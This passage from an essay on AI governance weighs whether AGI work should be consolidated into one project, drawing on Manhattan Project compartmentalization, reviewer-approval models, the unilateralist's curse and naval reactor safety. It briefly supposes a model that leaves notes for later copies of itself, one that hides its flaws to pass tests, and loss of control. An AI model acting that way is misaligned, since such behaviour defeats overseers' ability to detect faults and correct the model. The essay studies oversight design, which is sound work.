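Researchers in a merged project could compare all its models and training records only if its security rules allowed it. Those rules would probably be strict, because the project would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to steal the most advanced AI.

### Is one project easier to protect?

Forethought's note on a single Western project gives two reasons why such a project might be more secure than several companies. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more to spend on security than any one company, and would probably get the US government's best protection. That protection could be decisive. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined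 foreign state from stealing model weights.

On the other hand, a single project might provoke more serious attacks earlier, leaving less time to build defences. It could also be too big to guard well. Spies could try to recruit any employee or break into any building, so if the project had many more people and buildings than the separate companies combined, thieves would have more openings than they do now.

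Suppose three companies each have a 10 percent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). A merged project would therefore make a theft less likely even if its risk were 20 percent, twice that of each company, but a thief would get the combined work of all three.

The government could also protect several companies, either by providing the security or by requiring it. Forethought thinks that companies might meet very high standards if they had to do so to stay in such a lucrative business, and that research could make strong security cheaper. It has no firm view on whether merging would make theft less likely overall, but expects merging to work better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to defeat good defences.

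### How compartmentalization works

Guards and encryption don't stop a thief who works for the project. The usual defence against insiders is compartmentalization, the rule that people learn only what their own task requires. Security officers divide the secrets by task, and anyone who wants to see more than their part has to persuade an officer that the job requires it. Only a few people at the top see everything.

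Suppose a project has 1,000 staff, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year of leaking everything they know. If they all know everything, there is a 63 percent chance that all the project's secrets leak within a year. If the project divides its staff into ten compartments of 100 people, the chance of some leak is the same, but the secrets of any particular compartment have only a 9.5 percent chance of leaking.

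The rule also hides dangers that people can recognise only by combining facts from different compartments. In an AI project, one team might know that a model has learned to leave notes for later copies of itself, while another knows that all the test machines can write to the same folder. Neither team would have reason for alarm without knowing what the other knows. Warnings can fail to reach the right people even without such a rule, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, and compartmentalization would forbid staff from sharing some of the information those people need.

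### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's exception

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-known test of compartmentalization, but it also consolidated scattered work. David Hawkins's official history, quoted in Los Alamos Science (1983), says that the lack of an organisation "united in one locality" had seriously hampered even the early work on the bomb's specifications. The Army therefore brought the bomb's designers together at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

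General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, insisted on compartmentalization. This made sense for most of his workforce, who built and ran factories and didn't need to know how to design a bomb. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) says Groves understood that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical components. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project separated the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary form, staff had to call uranium "Tuballoy" or risk imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*.

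Oppenheimer secured a much freer exchange of information inside Los Alamos. Robert Serber's lectures in April 1943 explained the principles of both types of bomb, as *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts, and the scientific staff could hear about one another's problems at a regular colloquium. But information was still restricted between Los Alamos and the other sites. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, thought this would prevent effective contact with people whose work the laboratory depended on. He resigned on 26 April 1943, telling Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back" (*Here's your damned organization chart*).

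### The danger at Oak Ridge

Condon was right about Oak Ridge. When an atom of uranium-235, the explosive form, splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If enough uranium-235 is close together, this becomes a chain reaction. Water slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily, so an amount that is harmless when dry can start a chain reaction in solution. The main danger is a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby.

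The fullest first-hand account is *Los Alamos From Below*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, who was then a junior group leader. Staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring their uranium-235, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a senior physicist, wanted to go and see what they were doing. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but Segrè insisted.

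Walking through the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate solution. They told him they would handle purified uranium the same way, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and had correctly worked out that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. It didn't know that water cut the dangerous amount, by Feynman's rough estimate, to less than a hundredth of that. The Army first complained that Segrè had upset people by letting information reach them.

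Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely be in one place. One group worked on solutions, and Feynman's worked on dry powder. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found that the situation was worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium in one room but missed more boxes on the other side of the same wall. Staff could fix the problems simply, by adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and spacing the boxes farther apart.

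The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give people the rules without the physics. Feynman replied that they couldn't obey the rules unless they understood how the process worked. He added that Los Alamos would otherwise not accept responsibility for the plant's safety, which Oppenheimer had told him to say if necessary. The colonel agreed after five minutes' thought. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and engineers began redesigning the plants.

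A few months later Feynman came back to review the plans for a new plant, which was supposed to stay safe if any single valve stuck. He couldn't read the blueprints, so to learn whether one symbol meant a valve, he pointed at it and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and found a flaw. Feynman's guess was lucky, but the engineers recognised the flaw themselves, which they could hardly have done before someone explained the danger to them.

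Feynman told this story long afterwards and may have embellished it, but *Searching for a response* (2019), a study of his wartime work on amplifiers, also says that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to prevent an accidental chain reaction. The historian Peter Galison, in *Pragmatism at War*, says that Feynman, not Segrè, discovered the danger, in barrels of waste. But he agrees on the important point that the engineers knew how much uranium-235 would start a chain reaction and had not allowed for the water.

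Secrecy was only part of the cause. In a short history reprinted in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (1992), Hugh Paxton of Los Alamos wrote that engineers had to design the wartime plants without guidance on accidental chain reactions. Nobody could do the necessary experiments until there was enough enriched material. With full sharing, the Oak Ridge staff would have known that water was dangerous, which was elementary knowledge at Los Alamos, but they still would not have had precise limits.

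### What the rule did to detection and speed

The people at Los Alamos who knew the physics couldn't see the containers at Oak Ridge, where the staff didn't know the physics. Segrè found the danger because he knew the physics and saw the containers when he went to Oak Ridge to sort out a measurement problem. He might never have gone if Oak Ridge had measured its uranium correctly.

A channel for reporting concerns wouldn't have helped at Oak Ridge, because nobody there had a concern to report. This is a serious problem for a compartmentalized AGI project, since many of its safeguards would depend on staff recognising that something was wrong.

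Paxton's later advice on safety supports Feynman's insistence on explaining the physics. In a 1972 Los Alamos report, also reprinted by Schlesser, Paxton argued that the supervisors closest to the work should be responsible for preventing accidents. When distant managers control the details, people become less alert and assume that someone else is looking after them. Inflexible rules also tempt people to improvise. An operator who knows why boxes must stand apart can apply that reason to a situation the rule's author didn't foresee, such as boxes behind a wall.

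Understanding the danger doesn't guarantee safety, though. The physicists at Los Alamos knew more about chain reactions than anyone, yet they kept doing experiments by hand until a second fatal accident, in 1946, killed Louis Slotin. Paxton blamed this practice on the urgency of wartime work. Dixon Callihan of Oak Ridge, who had learned the hand technique from Slotin, designed a laboratory with remote controls instead, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*.

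Feynman also saw secrecy slow work within Los Alamos. The Army had sent young technicians to run the machines that calculated how the bomb would explode, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant. The group had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, and the group then finished nine problems in three months, a ninefold increase in speed.

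Secrecy can't explain the whole difference. Feynman had just taken over from a manager who had stopped supervising the work, and the group also began running two or three problems through the machines at once. But the technicians invented some of the improvements themselves. They noticed that an error on one punched card at first affected only its neighbours, so they recalculated about ten cards around it instead of the full set of 50. Because they knew what the numbers meant, they also understood what a higher pressure implied for the bomb's energy, which would have made a nonsensical result easier to recognise.

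### Spies got through anyway

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. *The atomic bomb* says that other security breaches in the Manhattan Project also contributed to the post-war nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The freedom inside Los Alamos let Fuchs learn more than his task required, so defenders of compartmentalization could reasonably blame it for his leaks. But he worked on the theory of the bomb and would have known a great deal even under Groves's strictest rule. The rule did much more to limit what a spy at Oak Ridge could learn. Nobody can say how many leaks it prevented, because historians can count only the spies who were caught. Groves could also point out that the project succeeded in about three years with the rule in place.

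Feynman's stories about locks suggest that the Manhattan Project neglected cheaper kinds of security. Secret papers were kept in wooden cabinets with ordinary padlocks, and people could pull some of them out from below without opening the lock. After the war, a colleague who was tired of walking to the guarded library had every document in it copied and kept the copies in nine cabinets in his office. Feynman guessed the combination to all nine, 27-18-28, which comes from the mathematical constant *e*. A project that gathers every record in one place also has to protect the copies people make for convenience.

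An AGI project has one advantage over Los Alamos, because its researchers can study a model through a monitored computer system without being able to copy its weights. The project could therefore let very few people copy the weights while still letting hundreds run experiments and read training records. Research ideas are harder to protect, because anyone who understands a new training method can take that knowledge with them when they leave.

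### The cryptography findings of December 2026

AI companies have begun to face the same trade-off. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, didn't share the weaknesses.

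Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Only a small team coordinating with the agency was to do any further work, according to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause and attributed it partly to a fear that China could steal the work, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA pushed back on these reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement announced no pause.

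Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to hide the details, and outsiders could check them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explained that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify, because anyone could run the code on a weaker version of HAWK for a few hours and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof could help verify such a result, but human experts would often still have to check that the theorem had been stated correctly.

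Restricting access to the December findings leaves fewer experts to do that sort of checking. The companies could be wrong about how serious the weaknesses are, or about which systems have them, and outside cryptographers who might catch the mistake can't see the findings. The two companies made their discoveries separately, which provides some reassurance. A single project would have had to arrange for separate work deliberately.

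The secrecy does less harm here than at Oak Ridge, because organisations can replace their encryption without understanding the attack. The NSA can tell them to move to the newer standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. However, an organisation that can't replace everything at once does need to know what to replace first.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepted that such discoveries should be disclosed carefully, particularly when people need time to repair their systems, but opposed slowing the research. People trust a cipher because experts have spent years trying and failing to break it, so with less research, that trust would have less basis. No one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. If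 the Americans stopped looking, their adversaries could still find the same weaknesses, and defenders would have less warning.

Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. But the events fit her argument, since two competing companies found weaknesses within months of each other. The best reply, which VandeHei attributes to intelligence officials, is that an adversary could steal an attack that a laboratory has worked out, and this might be much quicker than discovering it. That is a good reason to limit who can see the results. It justifies stopping the research only if the risk of theft outweighs the value of an early warning. Whether it does depends on how far behind the adversary is and how quickly defenders can act.

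VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to a "secret regulatory regime" and mostly approved of it. But if officials block a safe model or pass a dangerous one, outsiders have no way to notice the mistake. The same would be true of nearly all decisions in a government AGI project.

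### Who needs to know what

Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government project would require technical teams to give early notice of worrying abilities. They would also report at regular intervals and whenever they increased the effective computing power behind a model by a set amount. The reports would go to the board, named government officials, the internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team.

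For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could use a dissent channel that would have to resolve the dispute as well as record it. Someone else would argue their case so that they could stay anonymous.

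These channels carry warnings upwards, but at Oak Ridge the missing information had to travel sideways and down, to people who didn't know they needed it. To catch errors of both kinds, a project would have to share at least this much:

| People | What they need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who train or run a system | How it could fail, and the reason for each safety rule | Copies of the weights, and most other teams' methods |
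| Researchers looking for the cause of a fault | Training records, intermediate models and the means to experiment on them | The ability to take the weights away |
| Reviewers and auditors | Every team's work and incident records, including visits in person | The ability to take the weights away |
| Leaders who can stop the work | Prompt reports of dangerous abilities and unresolved disagreements | Most technical detail |
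| Outsiders who must protect themselves | Which systems are at risk, what to change and how soon | The method of attack |

Reviewers are the hardest group to provide for. They have to be free to look into other people's compartments, as Segrè did, and there must be enough of them that finding a danger doesn't depend on a chance visit. They would also know more than almost anyone else in the project, so each would be as useful to a foreign government as Fuchs was.

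## Which structure lets fewer bad decisions through?

Even reviewers with full access can let a dangerous model through if a project combines their judgments badly. The project could require all of them to approve a model, or go ahead if any one of them does. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), modelled this choice to compare central planning with markets. They assumed that everyone who judges proposals sometimes makes mistakes.

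### Two reviewers, two arrangements

In the model, proposals are either good or bad, and reviewers can tell each other only whether they accept or reject. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if every reviewer in turn accepts it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if any one of several independent reviewers accepts it, much as an inventor can try a second company after the first says no.

Suppose each reviewer accepts a proposal with probability p, independently of the other. A two-step hierarchy then accepts it with probability p². In a two-member polyarchy, the first reviewer accepts it with probability p, and if not, the second may still accept it. The total is p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p². If a reviewer accepts 80 percent of good proposals and 30 percent of bad ones, the results are:

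| Structure | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Two-step hierarchy | 64% | 9% |
| Two-member polyarchy | 96% | 51% |

The hierarchy lets far fewer bad proposals through, but it also throws away more than a third of the good ones.

Which structure is better depends on how much harm a bad proposal does relative to the benefit of a good one. Out of 100 proposals, 90 of them good, the hierarchy accepts 57.6 good and 0.9 bad on average, while the polyarchy accepts 86.4 good and 5.1 bad. The hierarchy therefore accepts 28.8 fewer good proposals and 4.2 fewer bad ones. It is better if the harm from accepting a bad proposal is more than 28.8/4.2, or about 6.9, times the benefit of accepting a good one.

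Sah and Stiglitz explain this by looking at the proposals on which two reviewers would disagree. If both reviewers judged every proposal, they would disagree on about 32 percent of the good ones and 42 percent of the bad ones. A polyarchy accepts all of these disputed proposals, and a hierarchy rejects them all. So a hierarchy is better whenever the disputed proposals would do more harm than good on average.

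The rarer bad proposals are, the more harm each one must do for the hierarchy to be the better structure. If half of all proposals are bad, the harm from a bad one only has to be 0.76 times the gain from a good one. If one in 10,000 is bad, the harm has to be about 7,600 times the gain. A loss of control over AI could easily be that bad, so under this model, strict approval is better for any release that might cause one, but not for routine product updates.

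### When reviewers adjust their standards

Sah and Stiglitz leaned towards polyarchy. In a 1984 working paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, they wrote that the conditions in which polyarchies do better "appear to be more plausible". They thought that unprofitable ideas usually outnumber profitable ones. At first this seems to conflict with their preference for polyarchy, because more bad proposals help the hierarchy in the example above.

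This happens because sensible reviewers adjust their standards to the structure they work in. In a fuller version of the paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) showed that members of a polyarchy become more cautious because they know that nobody will recheck what they accept and that others have already rejected some of the proposals they receive. Reviewers in a hierarchy can be more lenient because someone else also has to approve.

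Suppose that fewer than a third of proposals are good, that a bad one does as much harm as a good one does good, and that a very strict reviewer accepts half of the good ones and none of the bad. A polyarchy of two such reviewers accepts 75 percent of the good proposals and none of the bad. The best hierarchy has only one reviewer and accepts 50 percent of the good proposals, because a second reviewer would only reject more of them.

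This result is a poor guide to dangerous AI for two reasons. It depends on a standard so strict that nothing bad can meet it, but a model that hides its flaws might pass any test its developers devise. Each firm in the example also bears all the losses from its mistakes, while most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledged that effects on others may strengthen the case for hierarchy.

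### How many people should have to agree?

A committee can set its standard between the two extremes. In the example, a committee of three that needs two approvals would accept about 90 percent of good proposals and 22 percent of bad ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that a committee should require more than a majority if its members are more likely to accept a bad proposal than to reject a good one, and if a proposal picked at random would do more harm than good on average.

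The number of approvals needed rises with the stakes. If 90 percent of proposals are good, a committee of five reviewers like those in the example should require:

- three approvals if a bad acceptance costs between about 1.5 and 14 times the gain from a good one
- four approvals if it costs between 14 and 130 times as much
- all five if it costs between 130 and 1,200 times as much.

Above that, even a unanimous vote isn't enough evidence, and the committee should reject everything until it has more or better reviewers. A vote on a potentially catastrophic model might well be in this range.

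AI companies have internal reviews, so an industry is a polyarchy made up of hierarchies. Suppose five companies consider the same kind of model, and each needs two reviewers to agree before it goes ahead. If the model is bad, at least one company goes ahead with it 38 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a single project that uses the same two-step review. Stricter review inside each company can offset the added risk from having more companies. If every company requires four approvals, the chance that at least one goes ahead with a bad model falls from 38 to 4 percent, and the chance that at least one goes ahead with a good model is still 93 percent.

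A merged project could do better still with the same 20 reviewers by requiring 11 of them to approve. It would then accept 99.7 percent of good models and only 1.7 percent of bad ones, provided that all 20 judge independently. But a committee takes more work than a hierarchy, because every member has to examine every proposal, while a hierarchy drops a proposal at the first rejection.

### A test on mutual funds

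*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) reports the first large test of the model. The test covered 609 American mutual funds, which made 153,457 decisions to buy a stock between late 2004 and early 2007. In 233 of the funds, the managers had to agree on each purchase. In 52, several managers each bought independently, and the other 324 had a single manager.

Csaszar counted a purchase as bad if the stock then did worse than the average stock the fund might have bought, and counted an omission if the fund passed over a stock that did better than that average. To compare funds that invest in different things, Csaszar compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios drawn from stocks it had recently held.

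The results matched the model. Managers who bought independently chose 30 to 50 percent more stocks than managers who had to agree, missing fewer good ones but buying more bad ones. Funds with a single manager fell in between, though those differences were not statistically significant. When Csaszar added the two kinds of error together, all three structures did about as well as picking stocks at random.

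Structure alone explained less than 1 percent of the variation in either kind of error, which is unsurprising given how unpredictable stock prices are. Csaszar also had to infer each fund's structure from a short description written in December 2007, and assumed that joint managers needed to agree unless the description indicated otherwise. So the study is decent evidence of which errors each structure tends to make, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be at an AI developer. Unlike an AI developer, a fund has no reason to prefer one kind of error, because it loses as much from missing a good stock as from buying an equally bad one.

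Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* describes another study, by Saurin Patel, Sergei Sarkissian and Yu Xia, in which egalitarian teams earned higher returns than hierarchical ones. Managers with equal power may still have to agree on every purchase, so the study doesn't test the same model.

### The most optimistic developer decides

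A company that releases a dangerous AI model has accepted a project it should have rejected. If several companies can build such a model and each decides for itself whether to release it, they form a polyarchy, and the model is released as soon as the most optimistic company approves it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed this problem for people who all want what is best for everyone. Each person estimates the value of an action, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each of N people has probability p of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting excess of harmful actions the unilateralist's curse.

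In one of their examples, the true value of the action is −1, and each person's error in estimating it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person deciding alone mistakenly takes the action 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent. Nobody in the example is greedy or in a hurry, so the curse would remain even if AI companies stopped racing and cared only about the public good.

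People can counter the curse without merging. They can share their evidence, vote, or each require a larger expected benefit before acting. Someone who finds that everyone else has declined to act should suspect that their own estimate is too high. When harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each person should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when two people could act, or 1 when four could. In the example with five people, majority rule cuts the chance of the mistake from 58 percent to 3 percent.

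American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They resumed under guidelines set at the Asilomar conference the following February. But the AI company most confident in its model has the most reason to ignore such an agreement. A merged project or a binding law could enforce the group's decision.

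The curse also works in reverse. If any one of five reviewers can block an action, the group will block useful ones too often, for the same mathematical reason. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. A single AI project that needed everyone's consent would therefore block many good ideas, including some that would make AI safer.

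The short essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that individuals who defied the majority have often done great good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have helped in the past, when other pressures already made people conform too much, but add that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

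Some readers of the essay replied that technology is now more likely to have irreversible effects worldwide. That is a good reply for AI releases. But Petrov prevented a possible disaster, and Daniel Ellsberg, whom Bostrom and colleagues discuss, leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. Neither act resembles releasing a dangerous technology. It makes sense to let individuals sound a warning alone but require wide agreement for a release. One reader similarly suggested that people should think for themselves but act together.

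### More projects, more attempts

Some supporters of consolidation argue more broadly that each additional project adds risk. They compare building an AGI to drawing from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned systems, where a single bad draw could be catastrophic. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, five projects making one attempt each have a 41 percent chance of causing at least one. The 2013 race model left out this danger.

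The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but all of them are open to question:

- It counts one attempt per project. A monopoly that trained five generations of AGI would also make five attempts.
- It treats the attempts as independent. If every project relied on the same flawed method, five attempts would be about as dangerous as one.
- It assumes that other projects' aligned systems couldn't contain a misaligned one, because attack is easier than defence.

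Opponents of consolidation also reply that one careful project can make the others safer. It might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces AIs that seek power. It might also show that a company can follow strict safety practices and still make money, so its competitors could no longer use profit as an excuse for not following them.

A simple calculation shows when this reply works. Suppose each project has an independent 30 percent chance of finding a reliable alignment method before anyone builds AGI, and each then makes one attempt. A project without the method has either a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then:

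| Danger of an attempt without the method | One project | Five that share the method | Five that keep it secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 7% | 30% |
| 50% | 35% | 16% | 88% |

With the lower danger, five projects gain almost nothing over one, even if they are certain to share. With the higher danger, five chances to find the method are very valuable, but five projects are safer than one only if sharing is at least 74 percent likely. The careful project therefore helps most when AGI is very dangerous by default, which is also when secrecy does the most harm.

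A company that found a way to make AI reliably safe might keep it secret, because the method could be worth a great deal of money. Few people might be able to verify that the method worked, although other companies could rely on a regulator's experts. Warnings probably spread more easily than methods because keeping them secret is less valuable. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in soon led Anthropic to check its own records.

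The answer also depends on how bad a failure would be. While AI failures are recoverable, several projects can make mistakes and copy whichever does best. Once one system could do irreversible damage, the others might have no time to learn from its failure, and the number of attempts would matter more because any of them could cause that damage. Someone could therefore reasonably favour several projects now and fewer later.

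### Alarms work the other way

The percentages in the first table change considerably if the proposal is to raise an alarm. Suppose each reviewer recognises 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly suspects 30 percent of safe ones. If either of two reviewers can stop the work, they stop 96 percent of dangerous models and 51 percent of safe ones. If both must agree to stop it, they stop 64 percent of dangerous models and 9 percent of safe ones. When missing a danger is much worse than a needless delay, one reviewer's alarm should be enough to stop the work.

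This is compatible with the case for strict approval, because if every reviewer has to approve a release, any of them can prevent it. The same structure is therefore a hierarchy for approving releases and a polyarchy for raising alarms. Sah and Stiglitz proved that this equivalence holds generally. A structure's safety therefore depends on what one person can do alone. Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government project fits this well, since one person could halt a training run but only the board could restart it. The restart review would also limit the harm from false alarms.

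Merging has a practical advantage here. As Sah and Stiglitz point out, members of an ordinary polyarchy don't need to tell one another what they have rejected, but a veto works only if everyone hears about it. Everyone must also obey it. A worried engineer at Google can't stop a training run at OpenAI, but could have that power if the projects merged.

A merged project could easily lose this advantage by sending warnings up a chain of command. If three managers in turn each pass on 80 percent of the genuine warnings they receive, only about 51 percent reach the top. Competitors and other outsiders can raise the alarm without going through them, as Hugging Face did when it announced the break-in.

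### Reviewers who think alike

All these figures assume that reviewers judge independently. Let ρ be the correlation between two reviewers' decisions, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. Both then accept a proposal with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With the same reviewers as before, the results change as follows:

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
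| Hierarchy accepts a bad proposal | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| Polyarchy accepts a bad proposal | 51% | 40.5% | 30% |
| At least one reviewer recognises a danger | 96% | 88% | 80% |

When reviewers always agree, the hierarchy and the polyarchy both approve the same decisions as a single reviewer would. A merged project is therefore a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense only if its reviewers form their own judgments. If ten people sign a safety case but nine of them trusted the first, the ten signatures are little better evidence of safety than one. A project whose head can overrule everyone in practice has only one reviewer, even if its rules require more.

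When separate companies' judgments are correlated, they are a little less likely to release a bad model, because there is less chance that one of them is unusually optimistic. But they are also less likely to notice a danger, so they lose some of the main benefit of being separate.

Reviewers can also weaken a hierarchy by relying on each other. Suppose two reviewers relax because each knows the other will check, and each accepts 55 percent of bad proposals instead of 30 percent. Together they accept about 30 percent, no better than one careful reviewer. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, some leniency is sensible because it saves good proposals, but the model assumes that reviewers know exactly how reliable the other check is, and real reviewers may overestimate it.

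Reviewers in a single project would probably have partly correlated judgments, since they would share training, tools and employers. The project could reduce this correlation by giving some reviewers separate authority, as the US Navy does in its submarine programme.

### Who chooses the reviewers?

Sah and Stiglitz also modelled how organisations choose their managers, each of whom is either competent or incompetent. The two managers in a polyarchy each choose their own successor, while the head of a hierarchy chooses both the next head and the next subordinate. The average quality of managers can be the same in both systems, but a hierarchy more often has two competent managers or two incompetent ones.

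Suppose competent managers choose a competent successor 90 percent of the time, and incompetent ones do so 20 percent of the time. In the long run, two thirds of managers are competent in either a polyarchy or a hierarchy. Both managers are incompetent 11 percent of the time in a polyarchy, but 22 percent of the time in a hierarchy, because one incompetent head can choose incompetent successors for both posts. Both are competent 44 percent of the time in a polyarchy and 55 percent in a hierarchy.

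For AI, the better system again depends on the kind of mistake. If one incompetent manager is enough to cause a disaster, the hierarchy is safer, since it has at least one incompetent manager 45 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the polyarchy. But the polyarchy is half as likely to have no competent managers, so it is safer if one competent manager is enough to notice a mistake and get it corrected. Sah and Stiglitz argue that a society that dislikes risk should prefer the polyarchy if average results are equal. They also suspect that markets correct bad appointments better, since badly run companies can go bankrupt.

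A monopoly on AGI would have no competitor to drive it out of business, so someone outside it would need the power to dismiss its head. The monopoly could also try to imitate a polyarchy by letting its divisions choose their own leaders. Sah and Stiglitz doubt that this would be equivalent to a real polyarchy unless the head firmly committed not to interfere, because a head with the right to intervene also has a duty to do so when something seems to be going wrong.

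## What do Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE show about a single owner?

The US Navy owns every American nuclear submarine, and its safety record over the past sixty years is excellent. That record is some of the best historical evidence that one owner can keep a dangerous technology safe. Two separate programmes produced it. Naval Reactors is responsible for the ships' nuclear reactors. SUBSAFE, the Submarine Safety Program, is responsible for keeping water out of a submarine and making sure the submarine can surface if water gets in.

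### Rickover's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. It belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and it controls naval reactors from design to disposal. NASA studied Naval Reactors to improve its own safety, and NASA (2003) describes how the programme worked two decades after Rickover left.

A small headquarters of about 380 people oversaw 103 reactors and two laboratories that employed 5,500. Nearly all the managers had technical training, including the public affairs officer. Storm Kauffman, the programme's head of reactor safety, explained at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Public Meeting* (2003) that officials who knew less than their contractors couldn't argue with them effectively. The director serves for eight years, the longest fixed term in the US military.

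To make a technical decision, an engineer drafted a letter and sent it to every interested group, with a pink copy for the director. Each group had to agree or, if it still objected after discussion, write a dissent. The director then heard both sides and decided. Contractors also had to record dissenting opinions in their recommendations and explain why they had rejected them. Naval officers at headquarters wore civilian clothes so that rank would not keep a junior materials expert from arguing with a captain who lacked that expertise.

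The programme deliberately gave its reactor safety section no veto and made it only one of about 25 sections. In *Technical Culture & Safety*, a Naval Reactors presentation, Mosquera (2004) argued that safety should be everyone's job, not mainly an oversight group's.

Crews and laboratories had to report even trivial faults. In 1991 Congress's auditors read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 reports from the programme's land-based reactors and found reports of blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes during training exercises. Staff had to find the cause of each fault and propose a way to stop it happening again. Headquarters reviewed the proposal, and other parts of the programme received the report so they could check for the same problem.

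### The loss of the Thresher

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's account of what probably happened.

Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, as long as the testing didn't delay the submarine. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. The Navy believes at least one failed at depth and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice then probably blocked the pipes carrying the air that should have forced water out of the ballast tanks.

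Some former submariners dispute this account. WHRO's *After its own submarine tragedy, the U.S. Navy adopted a safety program* (2023) quotes James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, who blames outdated manuals and a crew that had too little time to train. But if the Navy is right about the joints, its inspectors had noticed the fault and nobody had acted on it. No other American submarine fleet was competing with the Navy, which was hurrying because of its own schedule and the Cold War.

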